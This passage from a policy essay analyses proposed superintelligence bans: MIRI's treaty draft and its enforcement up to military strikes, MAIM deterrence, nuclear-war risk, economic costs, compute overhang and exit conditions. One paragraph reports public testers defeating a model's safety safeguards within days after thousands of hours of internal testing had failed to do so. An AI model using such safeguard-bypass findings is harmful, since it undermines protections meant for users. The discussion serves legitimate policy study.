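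A state that withdraws from a treaty is free of its duties once the notice period ends, but it remains responsible for earlier violations. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state has 12 months to give up its large chip clusters. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 1,000 times the training cap, so members could not safely wait for the notice period to end. A state that did this would break the agreement while still a member. Scher and colleagues would also let members act against it after it left, as they could against any other outsider.

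When a member seriously breaks a treaty, the others can suspend their own obligations. This is a poor remedy for a ban, because it lets everyone resume the dangerous work. Members harmed by the violation can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot include force.

The UN Charter allows force only when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence against an armed attack. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, and argue that superintelligence could arrive so quickly that states may need to act first. Lawyers who accept any right to strike first usually limit it to cases where an attack is about to happen. Training a model is not an armed attack, and perhaps nobody will know what the model can do until training ends. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor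 in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

Under the MIRI draft, members would agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression. That promise could not take away the rights of a country outside the agreement, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

### The responses in MIRI's draft

Any member could first ask another to explain a suspicious activity. The other government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the member could ask the Executive Council to help or to order a challenge inspection. The final step is what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware.

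| Response | Who can order it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member | A concern, even about an ambiguous situation |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | Credible information about dangerous AI activity |
| Denial of chips | Technical body for outsiders; Executive Council for members | None against an outsider; a finding of violation against a member |
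| Sanctions | Executive Council can call for them, but governments impose them | A finding of violation, if the Executive Council makes the call |
| Disruption of the project | Any member, acting alone | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, or of an imminent plan for it |

An attack on a suspected site is the most dangerous response and needs the least agreement. If China vetoed an inspection of a suspected Chinese site, the draft would still allow the United States to attack it on its own judgement. Scher and colleagues reason that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

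MIRI's annotated treaty, a second version of the plan, has a 15-member Executive Council that decides by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, but the United States or China could still lose a vote on an inspection, or on whether an attack was justified. This would restrain them better, but also make them less likely to sign.

An attack would require less evidence than it first appears to, because the annotated treaty counts unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would qualify, although many people already use that model. The attack would also have to be necessary and proportionate. That should rule out bombing a data centre over such a run, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the attack met those conditions.

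Other conditions are stricter. Except in emergencies, members would have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. An attacker would have to publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the coalition confirmed that the work had ended. It could not use the operation to seize territory or overthrow a government.

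Members would need permission to sell countries outside the treaty any advanced chip, which the annotated treaty defines as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That includes the processors in nearly all new phones and laptops. The threat of being denied these chips would give most countries a strong reason to cooperate, but carrying it out would hurt people who had nothing to do with AI.

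MIRI also mentions making new AI chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. If a country left the agreement, the others could disable chips it had already received by letting the licences lapse.

### Four earlier treaties

Scher and colleagues cite earlier arms-control treaties as models for many parts of their draft. The next table shows the response to a known violation of each of four treaties.

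| Treaty | Members | Inspection powers | Violation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 191 states have joined | Routine inspections of declared sites; special inspections on request | North Korea hid plutonium production | Negotiations, withdrawal, sanctions and about 50 warheads |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all states | None | Secret Soviet weapons programme | Private diplomatic pressure, but no penalty |
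| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 states | Routine and challenge inspections | Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining | Investigations, missile strikes and loss of voting rights |
| Montreal Protocol | All UN members | None; governments report their own data | Illegal CFC-11 production in China | Chinese enforcement, and emissions fell |

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection the following year, based partly on American intelligence. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

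A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, claiming it had only one day left of its earlier notice period. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The inspectors had done their job, but governments had 14 years of warning and did not find a response that worked. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher suggests treating countries that develop dangerous AI as pariahs, as North Korea was. MIRI concedes that the penalties did not stop North Korea.

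The Soviet case shows what can happen when the violator is a superpower. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention lets members complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and no member filed a complaint. Even after a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, American and British leaders mostly pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

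Force, or the threat of it, played a larger part in Syria but did not ensure lasting compliance. The government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of its declared stockpile. It later used sarin and chlorine. Russia vetoed the renewal of an international investigation in 2017, after the investigators had blamed Syria for a sarin attack. The United States struck a Syrian airbase that year, but Syria carried out another deadly chemical attack a year later. No member of the convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, a measure the MIRI draft also relies on.

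The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had the best result. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though governments reported almost no production. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulation foam. Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions soon returned to their earlier level. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and rich members pay poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Both measures helped persuade every country to join, which supports MIRI's plan to reserve chips for members.

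China's government had little reason to protect makers of cheap foam, whereas North Korea's leaders thought their survival depended on nuclear weapons. A government that saw superintelligence as essential to its power would probably behave more like North Korea.

### What makes AI harder to police

AI has far more civilian value than the banned goods in these cases. Scher notes that the CFC market was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, while Nvidia's stock was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market with a company's value exaggerates the difference, but he still thinks the AI industry is roughly 30 times as large. A country that broke the ban would also gain useful products. If other countries destroyed its data centres, they would also harm the hospitals and businesses that rely on them.

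A developer that lost its data centre could also still run a copy of a finished model abroad, whereas Syria could not use chemicals that inspectors had destroyed. Members would therefore have to stop a dangerous project before training ended, when the evidence of what the model could do would be weakest.

Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas companies build most advanced AI. A government might therefore learn of a violation only when another country asked about it, as may have happened with CFC-11. Consultation could then be enough, because the government could close the site itself. But five days is not long to investigate a company, and a foreign strike while the government was still investigating would be a terrible mistake.

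The draft's deadlines may be too long to keep up with AI development, yet leave too little time for diplomacy. The draft allows five days for an answer and one day to open a site, so the process can take six days even if the Executive Council decides immediately. In that time, about 4,800 H100s could complete a run at the training cap. A larger run, which would be more likely to produce something dangerous, would take longer on the same chips and leave more time to respond.

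Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips in use would let a violator restart development quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, which makes fast enforcement more important.

Countries might also be less tempted to cheat on a ban on superintelligence than on a ban on nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon makes its owner more powerful, but Scher argues that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill its owner too, though this would deter only governments that believe it.

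### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think states could restrain one another without a ban. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, argue that any country racing towards superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

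They argue that if one country alone controlled a superintelligence, it might be able to dominate all the others, and that if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to act, and they could, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, if nothing else worked, physical attacks. In the authors' view, a government that expected this response would not start the race.

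Hendrycks and colleagues consider this situation close to the current one. They think moving data centres underground would give little protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The sites could also be sabotaged during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues still think governments would have to work to keep the arrangement stable. Each side should know how the other would escalate, build its data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They compare that last step to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

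Hendrycks and colleagues agree with MIRI that restraint needs the threat of force behind it. They call a treaty without verification toothless, and doubt that armies would give up the abilities a moratorium would target. But their main trigger for sabotage is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, and they do not propose a fixed limit on training. They also see the standoff as temporary, while MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

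### Objections to deterrence

A country can deter only those AI projects it can detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without their plan. That is true, but it does not show that deterrence would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

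Countries may also not know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognise an attack. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a country could advance without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. But a blackout would be easier to notice than a small increase in a laboratory's automation.

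Even a clear trigger would be useless if it came too late. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from David Abecassis of MIRI that a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. They think most forecasts put it at months to years, which would give rivals time to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies having enough time as a key assumption, since sabotage helps only if rivals can spot a dangerous level of progress and stop it before AI surpasses people.

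According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the punishment is too weak. A country that gives in loses its project, and a country that races and suffers sabotage loses the same project, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs C, success is worth V to the government, and rivals disable it with probability s. If giving up is worth nothing, the threat works only when

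(1 − s) × V < C, so s > 1 − C / V

For a project that costs $200 billion and would be worth $4 trillion, rivals would have to succeed more than 95% of the time. An agreement could lower that figure, because a government that stopped would benefit from knowing that its rivals had stopped too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can help even if it does not stop the project. The violator would have to spend more on defence, might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. Rivals could also threaten targets other than AI, which would make the punishment harsher but bring the two sides closer to war.

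Better security could weaken deterrence that relies on the threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile threats would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect model weights from terrorists, so companies would have to make their AI projects secure enough to stop criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and disable.

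Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the theory as an example of hype about military AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney takes it more seriously but doubts that it describes what will happen. He assumes that the United States leads and estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together these make

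0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

The numbers are personal judgements, but they show how many things have to go right. Delaney also notes that China might hold back because it feared American retaliation or expected to catch up.

### The risk of nuclear war

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in Time that countries in an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics of a ban fear that such a strike could start a nuclear war. If American intelligence agencies concluded that a site in China was secretly training banned AI, and the United States bombed it despite China's denials, Chinese leaders might think a larger attack had begun and use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. Millions of people could die, even if the agencies were wrong and the site was an ordinary data centre.

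Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These precedents do not resolve the objection, because neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The bombing also made inspection harder. Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors after the 2025 strikes, and Iraq kept them out for four years. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, even though China did not yet have a bomb.

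Nuclear powers have usually responded to one another's treaty violations without military force. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and in 2019 it left the treaty. An American government that caught China cheating on an AI ban would probably consider restarting its own AI work before it considered bombing. That would avoid an immediate war, but it would restart the AI race, and China might already be ahead.

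Defenders of a ban answer that a race could also lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states in a race could not avoid escalation unless they also took cooperative measures, such as inspections. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, a separate game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman concluded that a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers. Their conclusion depends on leaders believing that the winner would gain overwhelming power, but Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence might not be able to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

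Any assessment of a ban therefore has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear war would be half as bad as human extinction, a ban that reduced the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points would be worth having unless it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 10 points. If an AI race were as likely to cause a nuclear war as enforcing the ban, enforcement would not increase the risk of nuclear war.

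To justify military enforcement, supporters would need to show that superintelligence is likely enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a strike would delay it long enough to matter despite copied software and hidden chips. They would also need good reason to think that milder measures had failed and that the violator would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Opponents would need to show not only that an airstrike is dangerous, but that enforcing a ban is more likely to cause a war than letting the race continue. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk.

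Some researchers would instead try to make the race less frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, and seeks to avoid disrupting American progress in AI. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first. These approaches might reduce the risk of war, but resilience against a foreign government would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that no government controlled.

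Supporters of a ban could reduce the risk by making force less necessary. If chips needed a licence to run, letting it expire would stop a project without attacking another country, and the owner would have agreed to this in advance. But chips secure enough for this may be years away, and older ones would keep working until someone replaced or modified them.

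## What a ban would cost and how it would end

How much people would lose under a ban depends mainly on whether it only stops companies from training new models or also switches off the ones people already use. Most proposals leave current products running. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful abilities that future AI might have, but want people to keep today's applications. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the US bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but would delay more powerful tools. The conclusion about existing chatbots is less certain because, as Reason argues, the bill's list of precursor traits could make some existing models illegal.

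The models behind the remaining products would also stop improving. During the American pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. OpenAI could keep ChatGPT online and change the software around the model, such as filters and search tools, but it could not retrain the model to update its knowledge or correct dangerous behavior. The MIRI draft is more lenient, allowing up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, enough to train one with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion more tokens.

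### The money at stake

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to late July, according to Fortune. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic was taking in more than $65 billion a year by the end of July.

Some of this would survive a halt on training. Anthropic's revenue comes from models it has already trained, and customers could keep paying for them while its training costs fell. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. If that ratio still held, a halt could make a developer more profitable for a while. Its shares would probably fall anyway, because investors have paid for growth that depends on better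 models. Nvidia would suffer sooner, since its customers would need fewer new chips.

The losses would spread well beyond the industry. Scher and colleagues list costs to financial markets among the drawbacks of their plan. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index at the end of 2025. If a ban cut their value by 30%, a pension fund that tracks the index would lose about 10%, even if no other company's shares fell.

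WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes President Trump's claim that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Bankruptcy is more plausible for OpenAI than for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's data-centre commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which the company could hardly pay without rapid growth. If it defaulted, its suppliers and lenders would bear part of the loss.

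Switching off existing models, as Miotti's 2023 treaty would require for the largest ones, would cost far more. Developers would lose their current revenue as well as their prospects. A business that had built a model into its software would have to replace the model with a weaker one or hire people to do the work.

### Delayed medicine and science

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He assumed millions of copies of a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and he expected experiments and clinical trials to slow it down somewhat. If he is right, a ban would postpone treatments that could save many millions of people. No system has yet come close to that pace. Amodei trained as a biologist and says he went into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up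 medical research, but he also has a commercial interest in the forecast.

Some of the benefits do not require frontier models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training it took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, judging by its published hardware and training time, so a laboratory could train a similar system under the MIRI draft without approval.

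The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more general case against long delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The condition is ordinary human mortality, and he counts only people who are alive now. In his simplest calculation, the average person has about 40 years left, but would live about 1,400 years if a safe superintelligence ended ageing. If p is the probability that it kills everyone, building it raises average life expectancy when

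(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 97%

Bostrom does not consider a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation leaves out how gains and losses are distributed among people, and it counts a person's tenth century of life as much as their first. His fuller models also allow for progress in safety research. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

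The 97% figure applies to a choice between building superintelligence and never building it, whereas most moratoria would only delay it. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence prevented all of these deaths from its first day, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lost. By this test, eliminating a 10% risk would justify a delay of up to about 13 years, and eliminating a 25% risk would justify up to about 33 years.

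That assumption strongly favours speed, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop and distribute treatments. There is also a conflict between generations that can't be seen in the average. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old about 0.1%, so the older person has far more to lose from each year of delay. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much longer halt, since extinction would prevent those people from ever living.

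The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this and feared that AI might kill him before he turned 65. He and Bostrom disagree partly about how much a delay would reduce the danger, and that question can't be settled by calculating life expectancy.

Delay could also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that superintelligence might protect humanity from threats such as engineered diseases. If those threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year halt would add about 1 percentage point of extinction risk, so it would lower the total risk only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that.

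### Surveillance

OpenAI's leaders once argued against trying to stop superintelligence because of the enforcement it would require. Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in a 2023 note, quoted in Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Its proposal does not explain how the world could prevent superintelligence from being built without the surveillance its leaders had warned about.

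Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse several parts of their plan, including the concentration of AI chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. For example, officials with access to a data centre might read an opposition politician's conversations with a chatbot. To reduce this danger, Scher and colleagues suggest sharing control among several countries, defining each power narrowly and making its use public. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. That is a precedent for their plan, but it will not reassure people who object to the existing surveillance.

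Few people would have to declare their chips at first. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip to hold capability constant after

ln(16) / ln(3) ≈ 2.5 years

This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. They would accept close supervision of thousands of scientists to avoid having to supervise everyone with a powerful computer.

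### Who would gain power

Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism mainly by arguing that the present course would concentrate power more than a halt would. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this.

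The reply is most relevant to people who expect superintelligence to obey its owners. MIRI's researchers doubt that it would obey anyone, and they worry more that no human would hold power. Someone who thinks control will be easy has less reason to fear extinction, but might still support a halt to prevent a few executives from dominating everyone else.

Altman also worries about concentrated power. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview. He wants to slow development without stopping it. OpenAI argues that competition helps keep power dispersed.

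A ban on training would weaken that competition. xAI could keep selling Grok 4, while the MIRI draft would limit a new company's model to about 1/500 of Grok 4's training compute. The leading companies would have less reason to cut prices or improve their service. Existing open-weight models would provide some competition, and governments could regulate prices or require the leaders to license their models to others. None of this would reduce the power of governments, particularly those of the United States and China, which would control the treaty's main council.

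### The overhang argument

Some critics fear that a halt would make later development more dangerous by creating an overhang, meaning unused capability that builds up during a ban. A ban limits the size of training runs, but factories may keep making chips because people still need them to run existing models. Researchers may keep finding better methods, openly or in secret. When the ban ends, a company can use the accumulated chips and methods for one very large training run. That run produces several years of progress at once, and safety researchers never get to study the models that would have come in between.

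For a simple example, suppose the number of chips available for the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples. Effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, then grows by 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year. If a three-year halt slowed neither trend, the first run afterwards could use

7.5³ ≈ 420

times as much effective compute as the last one before the halt. The table compares this with halts that slow one or both trends. Research at half speed means that three years bring as much progress as one and a half years did before.

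| During a three-year halt | Increase when it ends | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and research continue as before | 420 times | 3 years |
| Chips continue, research at half speed | 81 times | 2.2 years |
| Chip stock frozen, research at half speed | 5 times | 0.8 years |
| Chip stock and research both frozen | None | None |

In each of these cases, AI ends up no more advanced than it would have been without the halt. The danger is how suddenly it would advance afterwards.

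Governments can limit the jump by capping the number of chips as well as the size of training runs. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres and block exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to Congress.wiki. The MIRI draft tracks new chips but doesn't cap production. Demand for chips would probably fall once companies could no longer train larger models, but the total number might still grow as more people used existing models.

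Governments could also end the halt gradually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisions a series of increases in the compute limit. For example, governments could raise the limit 81-fold in four threefold steps. At one step every six months, this would take two years, and researchers could test the new models after each step.

Defenders of a halt add that it gives researchers time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this with a hazard that falls during a pause:

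hazard after v months = w × e^(−m × v)

where w is the hazard at the start and m is the monthly rate at which research adds protection. If m were 5%, a 12-month pause would reduce the hazard by 45% and a 36-month pause by 83%. In one of the cases in the paper, a developer would need to pause for 35.5 months to keep later risk below a chosen ceiling, but its lead over its rivals would last only 12. This favours a joint halt over a pause by one company or country, though nobody has measured m. The rate might also be low during a halt, because researchers would have no newer models to study.

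An overhang could also make a halt easier to break. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), at the start of a halt, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. After two years of full compliance, it needs only 5.7 months, so inspectors would have less than half as long to discover a violation and persuade governments to act.

### Conditions for ending a halt

The proposals set very different conditions for resuming development. The table includes OpenAI's and Amodei's plans, which would stop a company only if its safeguards fell behind.

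| Proposal | Condition | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support | Nobody named |
| US bill: pause on advanced AI | A fully staffed department with rules in place | Probably the department, subject to the courts |
| US bill: ban on superintelligence | Repeal of the law | Congress |
| Sanders's data-centre bill | New laws to protect the public | Congress |
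| MIRI draft | AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Executive Council |
| Finke | Member states agree on conditions for raising the limit, then meet them | A new organisation |
| OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold | Left open |
| Amodei | Safety measures that match each threshold | A qualified agency |

*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2025 statement's two conditions in support of Sanders's earlier bill. Polls or a referendum could measure public support, but scientific consensus is harder to define. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpassed people at every task. Governments might disagree about whether to be reassured by the majority or alarmed by the 38%.

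The American pause would end when the government was ready to regulate AI, even if scientists had made no progress on controlling it. Sanders and Casar would have a board of experts advise the new department, but their summary does not give the board a vote on ending the pause. Their ban on superintelligence has no exit condition, and Landes notes that Congress would have to act again to undo it. The moratorium in Sanders's data-centre bill would also last until Congress acted, in this case by passing a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Congress.wiki lists workers' rights and electricity bills among the subjects the new laws must cover, so disagreement over either could prolong the moratorium for years.

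Scher and colleagues suggest conditions more closely tied to safety. Researchers might need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts might have to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. The conditions would also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

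### Who would judge safety

It is hard to find a condition for ending a ban that officials can check and that also shows AI is safe. Finke grades seven kinds of condition and finds that these two requirements conflict in several. A fixed date is very easy to check, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. Progress in preparing for advanced AI gets his highest grade for accuracy, but only a medium one for how easily states could verify it. A period without AI accidents is easier to verify, but it may show only that today's weaker systems are safe. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also deliberately cause an accident.

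Safety tests have a similar weakness, which matters most for the plans from OpenAI and Amodei. Finke describes an attempt to stop users from getting harmful answers from a model. In about 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got past the safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A regulator who relied on the first result would have approved safeguards that soon failed.

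A company that assessed its own safeguards would benefit from passing them. An independent council of scientists would have less to gain, but Finke warns that governments might reject its conclusions because they disagreed about which risks mattered or how much risk was acceptable. He therefore suggests that a new organisation propose the conditions, which the member states would have to approve.

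Finke's agreement would allow five years for this. If the members could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end, so supporters of a halt would have to win support for an extension. Under the MIRI draft, the halt would continue through such a disagreement, because the United States and China could each veto a change. Supporters of development would therefore have to persuade both countries.

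Finke would also let a country leave with four months' notice, compared with 12 in the MIRI draft. The shorter notice makes the agreement easier to join but also easier to abandon. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so if a country outside the agreement began building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

### Whether MIRI has an exit plan

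Some safety researchers who would rather continue development slowly under strict controls object that the MIRI draft has no real exit plan. They argue that a ban could hold back safety research and so prevent the progress that would allow the ban to end. They also doubt that governments would cooperate for decades, and say that similar agreements often broke down in their war games.

Defenders answer that the treaty's council could relax the rules once developers presented convincing evidence of safety. They think it would be premature to set detailed conditions now, because the council's members would know much more by then than anyone drafting a treaty today. Scher and colleagues add that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short, and that leaders who had prepared for a long halt could still end it early. Defenders therefore explain who would make the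 decision, but not how scientists would gather the evidence under a ban.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how a ban would end. Finke examined agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific criteria for ending the agreement entirely. Most have a fixed term or a right to withdraw. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later as the naval powers began to rearm.

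A long halt would also have more time to fail. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement may not last as long as necessary. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting it continue and ending the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves. They would be choosing in a hurry, with whatever overhang had built up and no agreed steps for raising the limits.
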